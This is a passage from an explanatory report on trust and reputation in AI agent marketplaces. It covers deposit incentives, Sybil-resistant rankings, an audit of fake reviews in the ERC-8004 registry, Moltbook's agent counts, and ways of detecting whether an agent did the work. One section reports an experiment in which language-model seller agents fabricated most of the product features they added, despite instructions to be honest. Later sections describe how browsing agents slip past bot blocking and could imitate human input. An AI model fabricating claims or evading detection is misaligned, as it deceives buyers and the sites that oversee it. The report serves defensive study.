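|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,802 | $198 | $2,802 |
| 10 | $4,085 | $915 | $2,085 |
| 26 | $2,957 | $2,043 | $957 |
| 52 | $1,749 | $3,251 | None |

If stealing once is more profitable than working honestly, so is stealing repeatedly. An agent that steals $1,000, spends ten weeks recovering and repeats this indefinitely has an income worth about $5,467, compared with $5,000 for honest work. An operator with a spare identity in good standing may recover much faster.

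The table also assumes that the market always catches the thief. If it catches half of all thefts, an agent that steals loses the $915 and its deposit only half the time. To deter a $3,000 theft, the two must then total $6,000, so the deposit must be $5,085. Somebody also has to decide whether an agent stole the money or merely did poor work, and an honest agent will be reluctant to post a large deposit if that judge is careless.

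### When a better reputation increases the temptation

A better reputation gives an agent more future income to protect but also more money to steal, and Gatta and colleagues show that either effect can dominate. An agent might keep a 6% fee and be able to steal 70% of what it handles. Every extra $1,000 of weekly business then adds $60 a week in fees and $700 to what it could steal. With a discount factor of 0.98, the extra fees are worth $3,000, so a better reputation makes the agent safer. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only $600, so the agent becomes more dangerous as its reputation improves. The factor is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so this danger is greater in markets where an agent gets occasional large jobs.

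The incentive to betray also depends on how much of its reputation an agent would keep afterward. If the agent can keep its identity and accept one bad rating, it keeps most of its reputation. For example, one rating of 1 after 400 ratings of 5 lowers the average only to 4.99. In the simulations, betrayal was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to restart from nothing. A market should therefore record a proven theft separately instead of averaging it with ordinary complaints about quality.

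Deposits make betrayal less tempting. In a simulation with the 6% fee, the 70% theft and a discount factor of 0.9, betrayal paid in some situations when there was no deposit, but in none when the deposit was 30% of the business handled. A larger deposit also ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable and can, in principle, make betrayal more tempting. With a weekly discount factor of 0.98, this happens only if locking up a dollar costs its owner more than 2 cents a week, about twenty times what the dollar would earn at 5% annual interest.

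A more practical drawback is that deposits can reduce effort. Gatta and colleagues found that among agents that stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may lower it. In their model, the deposit grows with the agent's business. If an extra $1,000 of business brings in $60 but requires another $500 in deposit, and tying up money costs 3%, the agent keeps only $45, so it has less reason to do the good work that attracts business. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents betrayal. A fixed deposit would avoid this effect but could become too small as the agent takes on larger jobs.

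The model leaves out false ratings and has not been fitted to data from a real market. It is most useful for showing which quantities a market operator needs to estimate, especially how quickly a new identity can attract business.

### Whether AI sellers respond to lost reputation

These calculations assume that the seller connects its conduct with its later losses. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language models that wrote product listings in a simulated market. Even when the models were instructed to be honest, 63 to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

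The simulated platform could not check sellers' claims, so it lowered their ratings based on buyers' complaints. It ignored complaint rates of up to about 7.5%, since some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Above that level, it penalised highly rated sellers more heavily, because buyers examine their claims less closely. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule and 89 to 96% under the other penalties.

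The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but on its own it barely changed what the sellers wrote. Their behaviour changed when the experimenters followed a fall in a seller's rating with a short note telling the seller to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A general reflection note given at the same moments had almost no effect.

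So a reputation penalty may not change the behavior of an agent that does not work out why it is losing sales. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less prompting. An operator who sees the losses can also change the agent's instructions. The experiment did not let sellers return under new names, and Yang and colleagues left collusion to future work. A rival with enough false buyers could push an honest seller's complaints above the 7.5% that the platform allows without penalty.

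### Why counting endorsements fails

An average rating weights every reviewer equally, so it has the same weakness as an equal vote. If an agent has four genuine ratings of 60 out of 100, twelve false ratings of 100 raise its average to 90. Many agents have hardly any ratings, so fewer false ones are needed. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites measurements of ERC-8004's public feedback registries in which a single top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's average above 90, at a cost of a few cents or less.

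An obvious improvement is to give more weight to reviewers who have good reputations themselves. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking of this kind called AgentRank-UC, based on the PageRank method that Google developed for web pages. It gives each agent a usage score, which depends on who hires it:

xⱼ = α · Σᵢ xᵢPᵢⱼ + (1 − α) · vⱼ

Here xⱼ is agent j's score, and Pᵢⱼ is the fraction of agent i's calls that go to j. Each agent passes on a fraction α of its own score to the agents it calls. The rest of each score comes from a baseline v, so newcomers don't start at zero. A competence score works the same way but gives more weight to calls with good results, low cost and low risk. The final ranking combines the two scores, so an agent that gets many calls but does mediocre work ranks lower.

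Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested AgentRank-UC in a simulated market with a group of 5 to 10 Sybil agents that mostly called one another. Across three kinds of task, the group got 11 to 12% of the total score under AgentRank-UC, compared with 14 to 17% when agents were ranked by usage alone and 8 to 9% when they were ranked by competence alone. If this market had 100 agents, as the paper's other experiments did, the group's score under AgentRank-UC was still higher than its 5 to 10% share of the agents.

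The simulated attack was also fairly easy to resist, because the Sybil agents did not fake their competence. The ranking relies on callers to report the results of their calls, so the Sybil agents could have reported each other's work as perfect. To discourage this, the proposal includes random audits of 1 to 5% of the relationships between agents.

If every agent has the same baseline, Sybils can take most of the total usage score by outnumbering honest agents. Suppose 900 Sybils join 100 honest agents, call only one another, and receive no calls from anyone else. If X is the Sybils' combined score and V their combined baseline, the formula gives X = αX + (1 − α)V, so X = V, which is 90% of the total. With α at 0.85, one Sybil can get about 41% of the total if all the others call only that one. The competence score has the same form, so an equal baseline leaves it open to the same attack.

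Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that such a group cannot take the entire ranking, but the group could still take most of the ranking under this guarantee. They suggest giving verified agents a larger baseline, which would solve much of the problem. The ranking would then depend on an anchor outside the network to establish which agents deserve that baseline, and on honest agents calling few Sybils and reporting results truthfully.

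### Trust as a limited flow

Flow-based systems avoid this problem by limiting how much trust can pass from honest agents to strangers. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity in dollars. A buyer can pay an unfamiliar seller only if chains of links between them have enough capacity for the payment.

Suppose two honest agents trust a stranger, one up to $30 and the other up to $20, and no other honest agent trusts anyone in the stranger's group. The stranger creates 10,000 more identities and gives them links worth $1 million to one another. Every chain from an honest buyer to any of these identities must still cross one of the two original links. Honest buyers can therefore have at most $50 at risk with the whole group at one time, however many identities it contains. The same reasoning applies to any cut, the network theory term for a set of links that separates the honest agents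 from the attacker.

Earlier systems used this idea to limit unwanted messages, false votes and marketplace fraud. AgentValve applies it to payments between AI agents on a blockchain. It starts with a few agents called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest, and works as follows:

1. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link from a TrustRoot with a capacity equal to the fee. Someone who wants honest buyers to risk $50 therefore has to pay $50, whether for one identity or divided among fifty.
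2. A buyer's software finds one or more chains of links to the seller. A program on the blockchain checks that they have enough capacity.
3. The program sends the payment directly to the seller. It also divides the amount among the chains and reserves each chain's part on every link in that chain. Two buyers paying at the same moment cannot use the same trust.
4. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth the amount paid. If the buyer is dissatisfied, it permanently removes the capacity. If the buyer gives a neutral rating or none by the deadline, it releases the capacity and adds nothing.

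A bad rating reduces what other buyers can lose to the same seller, but it does not refund the buyer who left it. A seller gains no trust by sending money to honest agents, because receiving a payment does not create a link back to the payer. False buyers therefore can't earn trust for their operator's sellers by buying from other sellers.

Attackers can also give honest sellers bad ratings, which destroys capacity that honest agents need. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting the length of each chain. An attacker first has to pay honest sellers to obtain links into the honest part of the network. If chains can have up to six links, each dollar paid can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents. The attacker may receive useful services for its money, so the net cost of the sabotage can be much lower than the amount paid.

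### How AgentValve performed

Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about $12, from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. Under rules that counted good reviews or summed their value, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the original limit. The proof implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly.

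AgentValve refused at least half of 100 sample payments, including 44 that were larger than the network could support by any route. It accepted 41 when each payment could use up to four chains of at most six links, and 50 when each could use up to eight chains of at most ten links. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents, each with six links of fairly high capacity, it accepted every sample payment under the looser limits. The method therefore suits a well-connected market better than a new one, where it turns away many honest sellers because nobody trusts them yet.

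Sending a payment over a single direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents, and longer routes cost more. Repeat business would often use a direct link, since in 87% of the transfers in the data, the sender had already made a transfer to the same recipient.

The guarantee depends on how carefully honest agents extend trust. If one of them gives a worthless $500 report a good rating, the attacker can take another $500, and other buyers who pay through that agent share the risk. A dishonest TrustRoot could do much more damage. Buyers also have to recognise bad work before the deadline. If they don't, the program restores the capacity and the attacker can take the same $50 again, so the guarantee limits losses at any one moment but not the total over a year. A malicious buyer can also block other payments by repeatedly reserving capacity and letting the deadline pass, a problem Zhang and colleagues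 have not fully solved.

A patient seller can raise the limit by doing good work. Suppose it pays a $50 fee, completes twenty $50 jobs and receives a good rating for each. Honest agents now trust it with up to $1,050. If it takes that much in new payments and delivers nothing, it has to pay another $50 to return. If it would also lose ten weeks' income, as in the earlier example, the market would need a deposit of more than $85 to deter the theft. If clients would hire it under a new name straight away, the deposit would have to be more than $1,000.

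## Checking an open agent registry for fake identities and reviews

Many registries collect agents and reviews for months before anyone checks whether they are genuine. Records under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering and rating agents, are public, so outsiders can audit them. Xiong and colleagues audited those on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Any agent market operator could apply much of their procedure to its own records. Anyone who wants to practise on a smaller set can use Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers the first 10,000 agents registered there.

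| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
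| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

A separate breakdown in the paper gives 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% for the last row, and Zhang and colleagues quote these figures. The differences do not change the overall pattern.

### Counting agents that offer a service

Xiong and colleagues checked whether each agent had a link to a registration file, whether the link worked, and whether the file followed the standard and listed an address for at least one service. The link was missing for 53% of agents on Ethereum and 37% on Base. Most agents on BSC had a valid file, but few of the files listed a service.

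The paper calls the listed services "live", but an agent only had to declare a service in its file to pass the test, so some of these services may never have answered a request. A working agent, however, failed if its file lacked the exact identifier that the standard requires.

An empty registration may just be a reserved name. But of the agents on Ethereum and BSC that gained a link after registration, more than 90% did so within a day, so an agent that is still empty after a week will probably stay empty. A registry can leave it out of search results without deleting it.

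Even the number of registered agents depends on the data source. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains, based on totals from a public interface on 3 August. Of these, 40,591 were on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had counted from the blockchain's own records in May. An auditor should count from the blockchain's own records where possible.

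### Measuring who owns the agents

If a few wallets own most of the agents, the registry has fewer independent participants than its total suggests. Ownership is much less concentrated on BSC than on the other two blockchains, but about half of BSC's agents share the same description of a trading agent. That description appeared 49,187 times, almost always on BSC. Across all three blockchains, the 98,702 agents with usable descriptions had only 14,530 different texts. Counting wallets cannot show whether the repeated description came from one operator using a new wallet for each agent or from a product with thousands of customers.

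Concentrated ownership can also wrongly suggest a Sybil operator. Xiong and colleagues looked at the 50 addresses on each blockchain that had received the most newly registered agents. An address associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base, then transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another project, Olas, kept 605 agents in one contract, each linked to a different service. An auditor therefore has to trace agents after registration and find out what the largest holders do before treating them as Sybil operators.

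### Linking reviews to payments

A genuine review normally follows a job. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach a file with evidence of a payment or task, but does not require or check this evidence. Xiong and colleagues found that 95.4% of the reviews whose files they could retrieve on Ethereum had no such evidence, as did 98.7% on Base and all of them on BSC.

Some reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever authorised the type of transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. The check counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review, but a real client could still fail it by using a free service or paying from another wallet. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggests that the blockchain may show only sparse traces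 of dealings that happen elsewhere.

Matching a payment to a particular agent is even harder. On Base, 669 reviews cited the unique number of an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into the same escrow contract, which holds clients' money until the work is finished. The payment record does not show which agent the money was for. A marketplace that handles its own payments can avoid this by giving each job a number and recording that number with the payment, the delivery and the review.

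Suspicious reviews can also be found without payment data, by checking whether the rated agent links to a registration file. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents did not. They had not published an address where clients could reach them, so it is hard to see what most of their reviewers could have been rating.

### Grouping reviewers by who funded them

A new wallet usually needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee for posting a review. An operator who sets up 50 wallets to praise one agent has to get that currency to all of them, and often sends it from the same place. Xiong and colleagues used this to group reviewers:

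1. They found the address that first sent currency to each reviewer.
2. They traced these payments back to a common source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group.
3. They merged groups on different blockchains if the same address had funded them.
4. They ignored smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, since these may be shared infrastructure.
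5. They flagged the reviewers who shared a source.

Timing, scores and labels played no part in the flag. The researchers used them afterwards to describe how the groups behaved. They calculated

fan-out = number of different agents rated / number of reviews

repeat share = 1 − (number of reviewer–agent pairs / number of reviews)

A group that repeatedly rates the same few agents has a low fan-out and a high repeat share. On Ethereum, one address had funded nine reviewers who left 90 reviews for three agents, a fan-out of 3/90, or 0.033. Their repeat share was 0.7, which means there were 27 reviewer–agent pairs. All nine reviewers had therefore rated all three agents, more than three times each on average. Almost 89% of the scores were 100.

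A different pattern appeared on Base, where one operator had funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions. Fifty-six had made exactly eight transactions before posting their ten reviews in a row. Eighty independent customers are very unlikely to behave like this. The flagging rule alone would have missed the group because it does not count smart contracts as funders. The researchers found it by tracing the contract's payments back to the person or program that had triggered them.

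These patterns are much stronger evidence than a shared funder. Xiong and colleagues found similar signs in the largest groups, but a reviewer could be flagged without showing any of them.

### Removing the flagged reviews

The last step is to delete every review by a flagged reviewer and recalculate the scores. On Ethereum, almost three quarters of reviewers were flagged, but they had written little more than a third of the reviews, so most rated agents kept at least one. On BSC, the 59.2% of reviewers who were flagged numbered only 45, but they had written nearly all the reviews. Twenty of them shared one funder and had left 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of BSC's total, for 312 agents.

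Some agents had both flagged and unflagged reviews. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 7 points, as one would expect if operators had been praising their own agents. On BSC and Base, the flagged reviews were harsher than the rest, and removing them raised the median agent's score by 10.3 and 9 points respectively. These harsher reviews could be sabotage, but they could also come from an automated service that rates every agent it finds, especially on Base, where common labels included "contractrisk" and "counterparty". These changes are rough because reviewers used different scales. On Base, for example, 730 reviews labelled "revenues" had values above 100.

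The share of reviews flagged as fake also depends heavily on how the auditor samples them. Trust Agent, a small tool for checking agents, applied its own filter to 498 reviews of 150 agents and flagged only 8.8%. According to Trust Agent, the two studies measured different populations. A few agents have so many reviews that they dominate any total. Trust Agent found one with 280,882 reviews from 62 reviewers. An operator should therefore report separately how many reviewers, reviews and agents a filter affects.

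### Innocent reasons for a shared funder

If a marketplace sends each of its 500 new customers a few cents to cover the cost of a review, all 500 have the same first funder, and the rule would flag them all. The same can happen to strangers who buy currency from one exchange and withdraw it to new wallets. Ignoring smart contracts would not exclude exchanges, because they often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, and Xiong and colleagues describe no separate step to exclude them. Similar timing can also be innocent, for example if a platform asks all its customers for reviews on the same day.

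The researchers did not test their rule on reviewers whose owners were known, so nobody knows how often it is wrong. On Base, the rule flagged the same share of reviews that cited a payment as of reviews that cited no payment or task (92.6%), which is a reason for caution. The operators of fake reviewers may have paid themselves or copied payment numbers from the public record, but the rule may also have flagged genuine customers who shared a funder.

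Zhang and colleagues call these groups "candidate" campaigns, which fits the evidence better than "coordinated Sybil behavior", the phrase Xiong and colleagues use in their abstract. There is no confirmed list of culprits, and the researchers deliberately did not connect addresses to real people. A false review also doesn't show that the agent's owner asked for it, since a rival or a rating service can review any agent without permission. A registry that banned every agent with a flagged review would remove 96.8% of the rated agents on Base.

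### What manipulation costs, and how to make it harder

Whatever the true number of false reviews, posting one is very cheap. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The registry also accepts scores far outside the usual range of 0 to 100. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to any target t if its score is

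(n + 1)t − nm

In the previous section, an agent with four ratings of 60 needed twelve false ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. Here, one rating of 210 would be enough. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received only 70 cents. That is about 259 times the cost of a false review, but it means most agents did not yet have much income worth stealing.

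Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each kind of score a fixed range and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes. A median would keep the rating of 210 from distorting the result, but not the twelve ratings of 100, because those outnumber the genuine ones. They also propose limiting each reviewer's influence on an agent, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder would restrain larger groups, but it would also reduce the weight of reviews from many genuine customers of an exchange or platform.

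Xiong and colleagues also propose tying reviews to a payment or task that others can verify, and making influence more expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their review. According to RNWY, the standard's developers had already considered requiring proof of payment but did not want to depend on one payment system. One participant in Ethereum's discussion thread on the standard argued that a deposit gives most applications too little security unless somebody can verify the work and settle disputes. Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, which they did not publish.

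Companies that display ERC-8004 scores can add their own protection in the meantime, but its effect depends on how they calculate the score. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives feedback half the weight in an agent's overall score and "sybil resistance" a fifth. When the validation registry is unavailable, the formula redistributes that registry's weight among the other parts. An agent with full marks for feedback and reliability, but none for Sybil resistance, would then score 76 out of 100. Reducing the weight of suspicious reviews is safer, because a large number of them then cannot make up for a poor result on the Sybil check.

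### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

A platform that records who owns each agent can directly compare its number of agents with its number of owners. In January 2026, the security company Wiz found that it could read the whole database of Moltbook, the social network for agents, using a key visible in the website's code. *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Moltbook set no limit on how quickly people could register agents. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he could register a million agents in minutes.

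The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner has. The Daily Wire reported that Nagli had registered about 500,000 of the agents himself, and without those the average falls to about 59. Even then, ten people with about 83,000 agents each could account for most of the total if nearly all the other owners had ten each. An auditor would need the number of agents registered to each owner, and would also want to know how many of those agents had ever posted.

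The ratio means that Moltbook's agent count did not show how many independent participants it had, which matters on a site where agents vote and build reputations. But the 17,000 figure is also a count of accounts, and a person with several email addresses could hold more than one.

The ratio also doesn't show that anyone was cheating, because Moltbook allowed people to run many agents. Wiz concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots. The number of owners supports the claim that people ran fleets, but establishing how far they controlled the posts requires other evidence, such as timing. Knowing who owned an account didn't establish who had used it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with one of the exposed access tokens could act as the agent it belonged to.

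### A checklist for operators

Much of what Xiong and colleagues could not establish was information that nobody had recorded at the time. They could read each registration file only as it stood at the end of the study, for instance, and could not tell whether a service had worked in March. An operator should log the following from the first day:

- **Agents:** the time of registration, the verified owner, every later change of owner, and a dated copy of each version of the registration file.
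- **Services:** the result of a regular test request to every address an agent lists.
- **Jobs:** one number that links the order, payment, delivery and review.
- **Reviewers:** the party behind each account, or a pseudonym that is unique to that person, along with the source of the account's first funds.
- **Reviews:** the original score and its scale, with any edits or withdrawals.
- **Flags:** the version of the rule that raised each flag, the evidence, the decision and the result of any appeal.

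These logs can reveal a lot about people's business, so the operator should restrict access to them and delete what it no longer needs.

Wrongly flagged agents and reviewers also need a way to clear themselves. ERC-8004 lets people attach a rebuttal or a spam warning to a review, as CryptoSlate explains, but the standard does not appoint anyone to decide who is right. A marketplace can do so for the scores it displays:

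1. Leave flagged reviews visible, but exclude them from the score until somebody has examined them. Don't suspend the agent or the reviewer on the strength of a shared funder alone.
2. Tell both the reviewer and the agent's owner which reviews are affected and why. It isn't necessary to reveal the exact thresholds, which would help attackers stay below them.
3. Accept different kinds of evidence. A job record can show that the reviewer was a customer, a personhood credential can show that two reviewers are different people without naming them, and a platform can confirm that it funded its users' wallets.
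4. Have someone other than the person who raised the flag decide the appeal within a fixed time, such as 14 days.
5. If the appeal succeeds, restore the reviews with their original dates. If the shared funder was an exchange, remove the flag from its other customers too, unless there is separate evidence against them.
6. Examine a random sample of flagged reviewers every month, including those who did not appeal. If 20 out of 100 turn out to be independent customers, the rule is wrong about one time in five and needs changing.
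7. Ban an account only when there is further evidence, such as reviews of jobs that never took place.

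## Establishing whether a person or an AI agent did the work

Moltbook's database showed how many people owned the agents, but not who wrote the posts. The site accepts a post from any program that has an agent's key, so owners can post text that no AI model produced. In early February 2026, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to admit only agents, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reported that people can get past it by hand.

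The opposite happens on sites for people, where an agent can act through a person's account. Some browsing agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, run in the user's browser and connect from the user's home, so a shop sees a regular customer's account even though an agent is choosing the goods. A translator on a freelance marketplace can pass every identity check and then have an agent do each job.

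A person and an AI agent often both contribute to a post. On Moltbook, owners write the files that give their agents a personality, topics and rules for posting. If an owner instructs an agent in such a file to despise humanity, and the agent later publishes a manifesto against humanity, the owner chose the message even though the agent wrote the words.

### Reading the gaps between posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used only the times of posts to try to distinguish those that agents made on their own from those that people prompted. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes each agent at regular intervals, which are at least four hours long on Moltbook. The agent then reads the site and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that prompting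 would make them uneven.

The study measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Here are two accounts with six posts each, and therefore five gaps. Both average one post every four hours.

| | Gaps between posts, in hours | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
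| Account B | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 4, 14 | 4 | 5.17 | 1.29 |

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. Account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over Moltbook's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts, fewer than a fifth, had the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

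### Whether uneven timing means a person

Li had no accounts whose true authorship was known, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned outage. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login token. Owners had to reconnect their agents when the site returned on 3 February. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after that, 87.7% had uneven timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the accounts with uneven timing.

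The paper's account of the outage is inconsistent. It gives a start time on 31 January, which would make the outage 68 hours long, and elsewhere a start on 1 February, which fits 44 hours. It also says that the regular accounts came back first because they did not need reconnecting, although the site had cancelled everyone's token. In any case, the order of return shows how quickly owners reconnected their agents, but an attentive owner could do so within an hour and then leave the agent to write everything itself.

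The outage may also have distorted the measurements. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except while the site was down. It would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.02, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. The method as described removes only gaps shorter than a second, so it would include the outage for any account that posted both before and after it.

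An agent can also produce uneven gaps by sometimes choosing not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, the coefficient of variation over a long period is √(1 − p). An agent that skips a quarter of its turns reaches 0.5, and one that skips three quarters reaches 0.87. Many of the undecided accounts could therefore be agents that nobody prompted. Skipping alone would not push an agent above 1 in the long run, but bursts of posts, a change of schedule or an unreliable server could.

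Scripts cause a different problem. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator flooded Moltbook with a slogan about "Karma for Karma", and 10a Labs counted 4,999 of these posts made in one minute. Li classed all 118 posts in a group with this slogan as coming from very irregular accounts. A person was certainly responsible for the flood, but must have used a program to post that quickly. The label "human-influenced" covers an owner who writes every word, one who occasionally suggests a topic, and one who runs a spam program. A program that publishes a person's own essays every four hours would look autonomous.

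If timing reveals prompting, accounts with uneven timing might also write differently. Li found no significant association between timing and signs such as advertising or phrases reporting that a task was finished. Timing did not match the characteristics of the owners' X accounts either. Li suggests that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That may be right, but it leaves the outage as the only real check on the method. When the posts were sorted by topic, more of those from accounts with uneven timing did fall into spam and advertising groups. This gives the method some support, though a script can also produce spam.

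Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of AI consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism. None of them started with an account that looked autonomous, but Li could classify only four of the six original posters by timing. Only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts looked autonomous, so four picked at random would include none that did about half the time. Li's other evidence is that these themes became less common after the outage. Anti-human posts, for example, fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. This could mean that owners had stopped prompting such posts, or that the themes had gone out of fashion.

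The evidence of coordination is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, which made up 32% of all comments in the first part of the study. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this so often. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li thinks could mean several operators or one operator with many different prompts. The timing is good evidence that the accounts worked together, but it doesn't show whether a model or a person composed the comments.

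To use Li's method, a platform needs to know its own agents' schedules. A customer service agent runs when a customer writes, so the gaps between its runs depend on the customers. Li acknowledges that an owner who knows about the test can also send prompts at regular times.

### How agents type, scroll and click

A website can observe much more than the time of a post. Two studies in 2026 used this additional information to build fingerprints, patterns that help identify the agent behind a visit. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) set up a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They sent seven browsing agents through these tasks, with 1,000 runs per agent, and had 56 students do every task three times. They then trained a program to identify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents.

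The program had an F1 score of 0.999 when it used typing, scrolling and mouse movement, but only 0.82 when it used browser details alone, such as fonts and screen size. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect. Browser details were not enough because three of the agents used similar browsers on the same computer and could look identical.

These agents made the pointer jump straight to the place they clicked, while people move it across the screen. Several agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once. The agent Manus did type, with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. People typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

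These scores come from tasks that were included in the program's training. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details brought it back to at least 0.93. But those details came from a small set of machines, and the paper describes an ordinary random split for its main test, so data from some of the students' computers probably appeared in both training and testing.

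*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents, each run 30 times through seven short test pages, with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only two of the six agents clicked it. A classifier identified every agent and person correctly from their behaviour. It was right 86% of the time using only the timing of requests, 82% using the headers that browsers send with each request, and 77% using the way they set up encrypted connections.

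Timing was especially poor at recognising people, with an F1 score of 0.54. This measured the pace of requests within one visit, so it does not directly test Li's method, but it is another reason to be careful about relying on timing alone. The human results for connections and headers are hard to generalise because all 30 people used the researchers' laptop, to protect their privacy, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal a particular machine, the human score for encrypted connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the score for behaviour stayed perfect.

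### What a software update changes

Wang and colleagues saw the browser fingerprint of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent change while they were collecting data. Skyvern, an open-source browsing agent, also behaved differently in the two studies. In the first, it typed the last 20 characters of a text with separate keystrokes about 10 milliseconds apart. In the second, it entered text without any keystrokes. The cause could be a newer version or a different set-up, but a detector that relied on those keystrokes would have missed Skyvern in the second study.

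Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect its accuracy to decline as agents change. Neither study tested agents whose makers were trying to imitate people. A programmer can make an agent draw a curved path between two clicks or vary the delay between keys without much difficulty. Copying every signal at once is harder, because the typing, pointer movements, browser details and connection all have to be consistent with one another.

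A site that relies on fingerprints should therefore regularly run the current version of each agent and compare the results with its stored patterns. It also needs a category for visitors it doesn't recognise. Wang and colleagues' program had to assign every visitor to one of eight known groups, so it could not label a visitor as a new agent.

### Agents that declare themselves

If an agent identifies itself, the site does not have to guess whether it is dealing with a person or an agent. With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs part of its web requests with a private key, and the site checks the signature. The signature is much harder to fake than a browser name, which any program can copy.

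Signing is voluntary, though. At least four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied did not sign their requests, and those that do sign can leave some requests unsigned. A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from the named agent, but an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose maker prefers not to sign.

Wang and colleagues also turned on the free AI-bot blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. Manus failed, and Cloudflare had probably recognised it because it identified itself. If sites block the agents that identify themselves and let the others through, makers have little reason to sign. A site that wants signatures should give signed agents something in return, such as a higher request limit.

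### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate test for agent work can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 10,000 accounts on a marketplace claim to belong to people doing their own work, but agents do the work in 2% of them. A test that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest accounts would flag 190 accounts where agents do the work and 490 honest ones.

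| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
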